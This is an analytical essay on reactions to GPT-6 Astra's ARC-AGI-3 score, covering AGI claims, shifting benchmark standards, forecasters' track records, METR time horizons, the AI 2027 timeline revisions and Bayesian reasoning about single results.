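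When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, Alberto concluded that "we are still quite far from AGI". But he also noted that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of the year if the trend continued. Sol usually identified what was happening in a game but failed to turn that into a plan, so he thought a score of 50% now required only better software around the model, not a more intelligent one.

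The extrapolation was close, since GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter less than two months later. His diagnosis was partly right. Later in July, OpenAI showed that better memory settings could nearly triple Sol's score on the public games, but only to 38.3%. He gave no date for his statement that AGI was still quite far off, so it can't be checked in the same way.

Anyone who took the March scores as a lasting limit of language models was proved wrong within six months. Chollet's narrower point about pretraining may still be correct. OpenAI attributes Astra to years of work on both pretraining and later training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, so Astra's success doesn't show that pretraining alone would have been enough.

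### The people who called Astra AGI

At the launch on 3 September, Greg Brockman said that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported. According to Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne*, he also said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When asked whether OpenAI was officially declaring AGI, he avoided the question and said that AGI had no sharp, measurable threshold. He was more direct with The Washington Post, saying "I think we're there", as quoted in El País' *GPT-6 Astra de OpenAI*.

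Brockman's main argument, as Blick summarises it, was that one system can now solve hard scientific problems and also do ordinary office work, using the same software people use. ARC-AGI-3 was not his main evidence. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, reads "Welcome to the AGI era" as a claim about history. The first smartphone lacked many features today's phones have, but it still began the smartphone era.

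If that is what Brockman meant, it will take years to find out whether he was right. If he meant that Astra already meets OpenAI's own definition, the launch results are good but don't show that it outperforms people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks.

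Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September, according to Diario TI. He added that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia processors and that another 400,000 were about to come online. Huang has an obvious commercial interest in the claim, but a better reason to discount it is that he had already said in March that AGI had been achieved, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*. The best models then scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so a high score can't have been what persuaded him.

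The consulting firm Forrester did cite the benchmark. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* presents Astra as the start of the first of four stages of AGI, which the firm had expected between 2026 and 2030. The forecast appears successful by Forrester's definition of AGI, which differs from OpenAI's. A system in Forrester's first stage has to carry out connected tasks over days, notice gaps in its own knowledge, and refine its actions using memory and self-criticism, but only within one domain and "under close supervision". OpenAI's definition, in its Charter, requires both breadth and autonomy, so a system could meet Forrester's definition without meeting OpenAI's.

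The commenter intenex drew the most direct inference from the score, arguing that a system is effectively AGI if it passes the best-known test of progress towards AGI after the test's makers have repeatedly made it harder. Another commenter objected that passing was never supposed to mean that. ARC Prize had said the same in March, long before any model came close to passing.

### The people who didn't

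According to TNW, Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote of Astra that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". This was cautious, but it didn't imply anything about how far away AGI was. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, said in a quote for OpenAI's launch post that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The two statements are compatible, because a system can match people at small games with fixed rules without matching them at everything they do.

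Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School prefers the term "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman at some things and unreliable at others, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story*. The term describes the test results fairly well, but it mostly shifts the disagreement to how many weaknesses a system can have and still count as general.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, thought before the launch that Astra's advance might turn out to be "merely incremental". OpenAI had announced Astra's solutions to open mathematical problems in August, but Marcus noted in *Two critical updates re* that a mathematician at Anthropic had reproduced about half of them within a day, using a model already on sale. Astra's advance on ARC-AGI-3 was clearly more than incremental, as the official score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Marcus's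 doubt looks more reasonable given Artificial Analysis's first overall ranking, where Astra only tied with its predecessor.

By 3 September, Marcus had accepted that Astra was probably a genuine advance. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) also called the result "extraordinarily vindicating". He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, meaning explicit representations of objects and the rules they follow, and ARC Prize had found that Astra wrote such representations in its notes. This finding supports his view that explicit rules are useful. It gives weaker support to the idea that developers must design a separate symbolic component, because a language model seems to have learned to write the notes itself. Marcus acknowledged that outsiders didn't know how Astra worked or how robust its world models were.

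Marcus wrote that success on ARC-AGI was not proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task", and predicted many problems with open-ended work in the real world. He expected Astra to do best where a computer can check the answer. That prediction has held up so far, as AI's most spectacular results since then have been mathematical proofs. In November, the newsletter writer thezvi reported in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, could solve extremely hard problems but had great difficulty working out what its user wanted. Most of the feedback he had seen was negative. This is the kind of weakness Marcus had in mind, though one writer's impression of a later model isn't a measurement.

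Marcus predicted what Astra would be bad at. His prediction could be entirely correct even if developers fixed all of those problems within two years.

### How Chollet changed his forecast

Chollet's reaction to Astra is the most interesting because he designed the benchmark and had predicted when a model would saturate it. On 3 September, he recalled that when ARC-AGI-3 came out, he had said a frontier model would do so "in about a year", depending on how much companies targeted it. Astra had arrived "about 2x faster" than he had anticipated, he said. "I think the speed of progress will surprise a lot of people," he added.

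Pixel Magazine reported two days later that Chollet had also moved his forecast for AGI to an earlier date, but it gave neither the old date nor the new one. The change still matters because he had long been sceptical of language models and had less reason than Brockman or Huang to exaggerate Astra's importance.

One Hacker News commenter asked whether six months was so different from a year, since forecasts are usually off by a factor of ten when progress is surprising. Another dismissed the forecast as an off-hand remark, though the February post shows that Chollet had made the same prediction in writing before the launch.

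By at least one measure, his forecast was also less wrong than he suggested. In February, he was discussing how models performed with a minimal harness. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the best score in early December was 81.2%. If a model saturates the benchmark with that harness in February or March 2027, his forecast of "about a year" will have been almost exactly right. Models progressed much faster than he expected only with the Provider Adapter.

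In October, a month after Chollet said all this, Afifi-Sabet's article made his 2024 remark about OpenAI the quote of the day. Readers who saw only the headline could easily have thought Chollet still expected AGI to be delayed.

### Do the goalposts keep moving?

Before models had passed ARC-AGI-3, a user in the *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions* thread predicted how people would react when they did. The user expected believers to take the scores as proof that AGI was seconds away, and cynics to list the models' mistakes. Chollet would accuse the companies of gaming the test, then release ARC-AGI-4.

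Much of this came true, including the plan for ARC-AGI-4. But the user was wrong about Chollet, who treated Astra's result as real progress and changed his forecast.

People who complain about moving goalposts have a point. In 2019, Chollet had high hopes for any program that reached human-level results on ARC, but when o3 did so, he proposed a new "enduring" benchmark, which lasted less than 15 months. Individual commentators have changed their criteria too. In July, Alberto wrote that "there is no AGI until ARC-AGI, in all its versions, is saturated", though he added we might have to wait even then. After Astra's launch, he called the invention of new tests a "coping mechanism" and said the only benchmark left was reality. He asked, for example, whether Astra would raise the world's economic output by 5% or 10% that year.

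ARC Prize says in its defence that its goal hasn't changed, since each benchmark is meant to measure whatever gap remains between AI and people. A reader of Alberto's July article compared this to Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which a test can refute a theory but never prove it. On this view, a low ARC-AGI score refutes the claim that a model has human-level intelligence, but even a score of 100% would be "irrelevant".

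The comparison with Popper explains why setting a new test after each success isn't automatically unfair, but calling a pass "irrelevant" goes too far. If failing the test is evidence that a system isn't AGI, then passing must be some evidence that it might be. Someone who counts only the failures will never change their mind, whatever AI systems do.

The people who announce AGI also change their standards. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter quoted Sam Altman's description of AGI as equivalent to a median human that a company could hire as a remote co-worker. Another quoted a 2023 interview in which Altman said he wouldn't consider OpenAI's mission done if its AI couldn't discover new physics, a standard very few human co-workers could meet. According to Blick, Brockman described AGI to the Financial Times as something close to a spiritual concept. A company with several definitions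 can announce success under whichever one its latest model comes closest to meeting.

ARC-AGI-4 could make the charge against ARC Prize more serious. If its tests of invention require ideas that most people could never produce, a system could fail the benchmark and still be as capable as an ordinary person.

Writing down the criteria before the results come in is one way to avoid the dispute. At the end of 2024, Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made a bet about ten tasks. On 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. Diario TI reports that three days later, in his reply to Huang, he estimated that Astra might manage one or two. People can reasonably disagree about whether doing all ten tasks would amount to AGI, but neither Marcus nor Brundage can replace them with harder ones if a model succeeds.

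## How have forecasters used benchmark results?

Forecasters attach dates and probabilities to their predictions, so we can check them more precisely than most remarks about ARC-AGI. Forecasts of benchmark scores are the easiest to check. Using those scores to predict the date of AGI takes a further step, and people who agree about next year's scores can disagree by decades about that date.

### The surprise on MATH

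In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley started a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted what the best scores on four benchmarks would be in June of each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes per question. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that the group had released. The best system at the time scored 6.9% on it.

The forecasters expected AI to score 12.7% by June 2022, but it scored 50.3%, as Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022). They had not expected it to pass 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly fast.

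The 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022, the date the forecasts were for, when a model called Minerva raised the record from about 7% in a single step. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters' main mistake was to give almost no probability to a jump of that size.

They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. They expected the best system to score 57%, but it scored about 68%. Progress on recognising actions in videos was somewhat faster than they expected, while progress was somewhat slower on adversarial CIFAR-10, which tests whether a system can recognise images that someone has altered to fool it.

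Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of that forecast.

Some forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt made his own predictions for June 2023, and his *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that both results fell comfortably within his range. The crowd on Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts from the public, did slightly better than him. Hypermind's forecasters again missed the MMLU result badly.

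### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held a larger contest in 2022, with 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on earlier questions of all kinds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts in the field | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
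| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Events with a 10% probability happen one time in ten, so a single miss like this would be weak evidence of poor forecasting. Four misses are stronger evidence, although they weren't independent, because better language models contributed to all of them. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and much more carbon capture than the world got.

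Steinhardt thinks the superforecasters did worse than the AI experts partly because many of them hadn't noticed Minerva when they made their initial forecasts. General forecasters can easily start from an out-of-date score when they predict AI progress.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, the newsletter AI Digest asked its readers to predict benchmark scores a year ahead. The 421 people who answered were far from a random sample. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Their median forecasts were still good, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. The half who expected such machines by 2030 predicted higher scores than the rest but were no more accurate.

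Forecasts made in 2026 have mostly been too low. In April and May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) about METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The experts' median forecast for the longest time horizon at an 80% success rate at the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

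The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, had a similar experience. In January 2026, she forecast a 50% time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a review of her predictions, that this forecast looked clearly too conservative by early March.

In June, traders in a small Manifold market, *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*, also put the chance at 15% before July 2026, 52% before January 2027 and 81% before July 2027. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness on 2 September, about four months before the traders' median date. Their error was much smaller than the one on MATH, even though every official score was below 2% when they were trading.

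| Forecast | Expected | Result | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | Far too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | about 68% | Too low |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10, June 2022 | 70.4% | Somewhat lower | Too high |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research), end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Very small |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Very small |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
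| OSWorld (computer use), end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (hacking contests), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| LEAP, 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Almost certainly too low |
| Manifold, date of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 | about January 2027 | September 2026 | Slightly late |

Forecasters have underestimated progress overall, but not on every test. They did worst in mathematics, where a new method could raise a score enormously within months. They overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, perhaps because they expected a benchmark that companies cared about so much to saturate quickly. Metaculus users also considered the question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, which resolved as "no".

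The forecasts for 2025 may have been good because forecasters had learned from the earlier surprises, or because this group of AI enthusiasts was optimistic enough to offset the usual tendency to underestimate progress. Even this group underestimated revenue. It expected the leading AI companies to have $16 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2025, and the figure was $30.4 billion.

### When the test changes

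A forecast of a score also depends on the benchmark staying the same. ARC Prize changed the ARC-AGI-3 scoring rule three weeks after the launch, when people had already traded on the Manifold market. The market's creator was "pretty annoyed" but had to accept the new rule, because nobody outside ARC Prize could calculate scores under the old one. The market also relied on ARC Prize's verified leaderboard, whose chart leaves out runs as expensive as Astra's, so traders could disagree even about whether a model had reached 50%.

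FrontierMath had a more serious flaw. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update that corrected errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). This is probably why Metaculus annulled the FrontierMath part of its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*.

### Writing benchmarks into the definition of AGI

One way to get from scores to a date is to define AGI by a list of tests and ask when a system will pass them all. Metaculus has two well-known questions of this kind. The easier one, about "weakly general" AI, requires a single system that can:

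- hold a text conversation in which judges can't reliably tell it from a person
- score at least 90% on sentences where it has to work out what a pronoun refers to
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions test, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

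The harder question requires a system that can:

- pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try hard to expose it
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, using a robot body
- average at least 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark on its first attempt

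A system could meet all four of the easier criteria without being what most people mean by AGI. None of them requires it to remember what it learned last week, finish a long project or notice that a client has asked for the wrong thing. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new memories on the profile by Hendrycks and colleagues, and a system with the same weakness could still meet all four criteria.

The criteria can also exclude a system that most people would call AGI. For example, the training data of today's language models probably contain more than ten SAT exams. A system that could do every office job in the world would fail the harder question if it couldn't control a robot. The question also stays open, whatever the systems can do, if no one arranges a two-hour Turing test with determined judges.

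The date therefore depends on whichever criterion is met last. Once AI can pass the exams and solve the programming problems, a forecast about "AGI" on the harder question is mostly about robots and when someone will organise a Turing test.

ARC-AGI isn't on either list, but it shows the risk of defining AGI by a benchmark score. If a forecasting question written in 2019 had counted a score of 85% on ARC-AGI-1 as AGI, the preview version of o3 would have met the criterion, even though the released version later failed ARC-AGI-2.

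In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, whether an AI that could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad wouldn't simply be AGI. Sanderson replied that it would be one more benchmark. In the 2026 interview *Grant Sanderson*, Patel conceded that Sanderson had been right.

Other questions are settled by people's judgement. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. LEAP's panellists forecast when most of them will agree that AGI exists. LEAP defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms 90% of human professionals on nearly all the non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

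In spring 2026, the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that the panel would agree on this before 2100, and expected agreement in 2050 if it happened. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. This criterion is hard to meet by accident because no single test result is enough, but it depends on how future panellists interpret the definition.

### How METR computes a time horizon

Forecasters can also estimate a date by extending a trend. Most benchmark percentages are bad for this because they stop at 100%. METR's time horizon has no such limit, and it is measured in hours of human work, a unit that people understand.

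METR starts with a collection of software tasks and finds or estimates how long each takes a human expert. It then has an AI agent attempt the tasks and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In simplified form:

*chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)*

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *b* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which the chance of success is one half.

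METR gave GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). These two figures imply that *b* is about 0.8. With that value, the curve gives GPT-5 a 94% chance of completing a typical five-minute task and a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The hours measure a task's difficulty, not how long the AI works. Ballerano explains in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* (2026) that a four-hour horizon doesn't mean the AI has an even chance of completing every four-hour task. It may always succeed at some and always fail at others.

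### Where the trend stands

By September 2026, METR's tests had stopped giving reliable results above 16 hours, because the best models could do nearly all the long tasks in the collection. METR published a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November. In their post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

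Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows about tenfold each year.

A working year of 2,000 hours is 50 times a working week of 40, so the horizon would have to double about 5.6 times to grow from a week to a year. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take about 20 months, and the horizon would reach a year in mid-2028. At six months per doubling, it would do so in the second half of 2029. As long as the trend continues, this difference in pace moves the date by only a little over a year.

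In June, the blogger Scott Alexander gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034, defining AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, he says he thinks AI is already intelligent enough for most of this work but gets confused and lacks initiative. He takes the rising time horizon on METR's graph as evidence that these weaknesses are shrinking. He puts the date later than the graph alone would suggest because AI might also have weaknesses that the current ones hide.

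### Objections to the time horizon

The trend assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found it false. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30. Advancing from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for AI than advancing from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

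So part of the earlier growth took little improvement in the models, because they were crossing the flat stretch. The flat stretch doesn't explain the recent growth, which took place well above 30 minutes, where Fithian found that difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time.

A more important objection is that a time horizon for software may not apply to other kinds of work, such as architecture or music. Faisal reports that the same models that can finish a week's worth of software work still fell short of people on open-ended work requiring judgement. The Remote Labor Index also supports the objection, because AI agents' success on freelance projects depended little on how long the projects took a person.

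In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the graph misleads even about AI research, citing data from inside OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The data show much shorter time horizons than the benchmarks do. At OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR trend predicts.

This evidence comes closer to real work than any benchmark, though it may reflect people's habits as well as the AI's ability. An engineer who is used to giving an AI one-hour tasks won't find out whether it could do a ten-hour one. Naam also had little data from Anthropic, the company where METR found the strongest signs of acceleration.

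### AI 2027: saturate the benchmark, then add the gaps

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It describes AI taking over AI research within a few years. One of the group's methods for dating this, called "benchmarks and gaps", tried to deal openly with the difference between a test and a job. It went roughly as follows:

1. Estimate when AI will match the best human experts on RE-Bench, METR's set of seven machine-learning problems.
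2. List what separates a system that can do this from one that could replace a company's programmers. It must handle longer tasks and much larger programs, work without an automatic score to guide it, coordinate several projects, and be fast and cheap enough.
3. Estimate how many months of progress each gap would take to close at the current pace, and add them up.
4. Shorten the total, because better AI will speed up the research that closes the later gaps.

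As an invented example, suppose AI saturates the benchmark at the start of 2026 and the gaps add up to 36 months. If AI makes research 1.5 times as fast on average, closing them takes 24 months, so the forecast is the start of 2028. The actual model drew each number at random from a range, thousands of times, to produce a spread of dates.

The list of gaps was sensible. Epoch AI likewise points out that RE-Bench problems come with quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code. However, forecasters can use scores to predict when step 1 will happen, but the sizes of the gaps come almost entirely from judgement, and they determine most of the answer.

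The best-known criticism came in June 2025 from a physicist who blogs as titotal. It focused on an assumption about time horizons, which the group used both for the longest gap and in a separate method. In many runs of the model, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, and infinitely many doublings fit into 45 months. The horizon then becomes infinite on the same date whether it starts at a minute or a day, so the current measurements hardly affect the forecast in those runs.

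Later doublings of task length may be easier than earlier ones, since a person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one. But a few data points can't distinguish a curve whose doublings speed up from an ordinary exponential, and the choice between them can change the forecast date by years.

Others compared the AI 2027 scenario with actual results. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a commenter in tdo's thread pointed out that the scenario's curve required an 80% time horizon of four hours by the end of the year, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes. Another noted that the scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores reaching 85% that month, when they were at 75%. Both were right that progress was behind the scenario. The best 80% horizon was an hour and a half in April 2026, and the top SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%.

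### How the authors revised their dates

The group replaced the method with a more elaborate model around the end of 2025 and has updated its forecasts several times since. The table gives median dates from two of the group's authors, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. An "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. A "Superhuman AI Researcher" passes a similar test for the whole research staff.

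| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Benchmarks were the main reason for the April change. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shortened the estimated doubling time of the time horizon from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered, from three years to one, the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, because one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings his forecast for an Automated Coder forward by about six months.

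By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had become less happy with time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they say they don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other methods, based on AI companies' revenue and on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers.

The simplest uplift calculation has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast, that the excess of this multiplier over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make programmers 20 times as fast. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast for the Automated Coder is May 2028. This method has a more clearly defined target than time-horizon forecasts do, but its starting point is weak because it relies partly on surveys of Anthropic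 employees, who probably overestimate how much AI helps them.

The November change also depended on benchmark scores, though less directly. Its main source was METR's report on Anthropic, which measured progress with the company's own version of Epoch AI's index, as The Indian Express notes. Scores on that index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

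In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) therefore moved their forecasts much earlier. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, whereas Lifland's previous median was about 2030. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

In August, the same authors had judged that real progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the AI 2027 scenario. Three months later, they thought AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario. A forecast that can change this much because of one report isn't a stable guide, though changing it was reasonable if the report is right. METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

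### Who else changed their forecast, and who didn't

That month, Patel wrote in his essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now thinks we are "only a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months away" from AI that equals the best human AI researchers, as Buntz quotes him in *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*. He expects AI to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*.

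His main reason was AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* quotes his argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI is good at, because both contain many fairly easy discoveries that nobody has had the persistence to make.

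The comparison is plausible for problems such as making a training program run faster, where a computer can measure success. It is weaker for research that needs months of computing time to test one idea, because a mathematician's failed proof uses almost no resources by comparison. Patel also has information that others can't check. Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026) recounts that in October he told the economist Tyler Cowen that someone at Anthropic expected AI to beat people at AI research within nine months but wouldn't say why.

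Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, still expects a longer wait. In a debate Patel published on 27 November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median estimate for full automation was 2040.

Epoch AI uses the forecasters Erdil and Lifland as examples to show that someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think AGI is far off. The two may agree about how fast scores will rise, but Erdil thinks the scores are weaker evidence of progress towards machines that can do every job than Lifland does. Another year of record scores would therefore change Lifland's forecast more than Erdil's, while evidence that AI was replacing workers across the economy should change both.

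Other sceptics base their case on the economics of research. Noahpinion summarises an argument by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that AI progress has sped up but each unit of progress now costs more, which suggests that new ideas are getting harder to find. Naam made a similar argument in September and added that there was no sign of acceleration. METR's report on Anthropic has since weakened his claim about acceleration, but not the argument about rising costs.

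The newsletter writer Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks people have recently changed their minds in the right direction, but that some have gone too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also thinks that anyone persuaded by METR's report should have been persuaded months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing how fast they were moving. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano is more alarmed. He sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development, according to Patel's summary, quoted in Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

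ARC-AGI played at most a small part in these changes. Patel relied on mathematics, and Lifland's group relied mainly on METR's report and the combined benchmark scores behind it. One of the group's supporting calculations uses Epoch AI's own index, where ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 are only two of dozens of tests. Chollet is the clearest case of a forecaster who responded to ARC-AGI-3 itself, as he brought his AGI forecast forward after Astra's result.

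## How far should one pass or failure move a belief about timing?

Chollet moved his AGI forecast earlier after a single result, while most other forecasters paid that result little attention. Both reactions can be reasonable. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, implies that how far a result should move someone depends on what they believed beforehand.

### Bayes' rule applied to one result

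The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. A probability of 20% equals odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

*odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio*

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A ratio of 1 leaves the belief unchanged.

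In an example with invented numbers, someone gives a 20% chance that superintelligence will arrive by a date several years away. They think an AI system has a 95% chance of passing a new benchmark within a year if superintelligence is coming by that date, and 70% if it isn't. The likelihood ratio for a pass is 0.95 ÷ 0.70, or about 1.36, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.34, a probability of about 25%. The ratio for a failure is 0.05 ÷ 0.30, or one sixth, which lowers the probability to 4%.

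The same sum is easier to follow if we imagine 100 possible futures, 20 of which contain superintelligence by the date:

| | Superintelligence by the date | No superintelligence by the date | Total | Chance of superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass within a year | 19 | 56 | 75 | 25% |
| No pass within a year | 1 | 24 | 25 | 4% |
| All futures | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |

A pass raises the belief by about 5 points and a failure lowers it by 16, because this person already thought a pass was likely. A pass is also three times as likely as a failure, so the changes cancel out on average (75% of 25.3% plus 25% of 4% is about 20%, the starting estimate). They cancel out whatever numbers we choose, so anyone who expects next year's results to raise their estimate on average should raise it now.

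An expected result also can't raise a belief above the old probability divided by the probability given to the result beforehand. In the example, that limit is 20% ÷ 0.75, or 27%. If the person had thought a pass 90% likely, the limit would be 22%. In July 2026, Alberto noted that ARC-AGI-3 would be saturated by the end of the year if the trend continued. A reader who trusted the trend enough to give a pass an 80% chance couldn't then let the pass alone raise a 20% belief above 25%.

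The size of the change depends heavily on the 70% estimate. If the person had thought a pass only 20% likely without superintelligence, a pass would raise the belief from 20% to 54%. So people who start with the same forecast and agree about a score can still disagree about how much it should change the forecast.

The person in the example has a three in four chance of slightly raising their estimate. A forecaster whose estimates keep rising a little isn't necessarily making a mistake, since an occasional large drop would balance the small rises. To tell whether they are reacting too slowly, we would need to check whether events they called 20% likely happen much more than 20% of the time.

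The rule forbids counting every outcome in favour of the same conclusion. In 1631, Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches, complained that the courts took both a prisoner's fear and her calm as proof of guilt. Sceptics do the same if they take a low score as a sign that AGI is far off and a high one only as a sign that the company gamed the test. Enthusiasts also do it if they take every pass as a sign that AGI is near and blame every failure on the harness.

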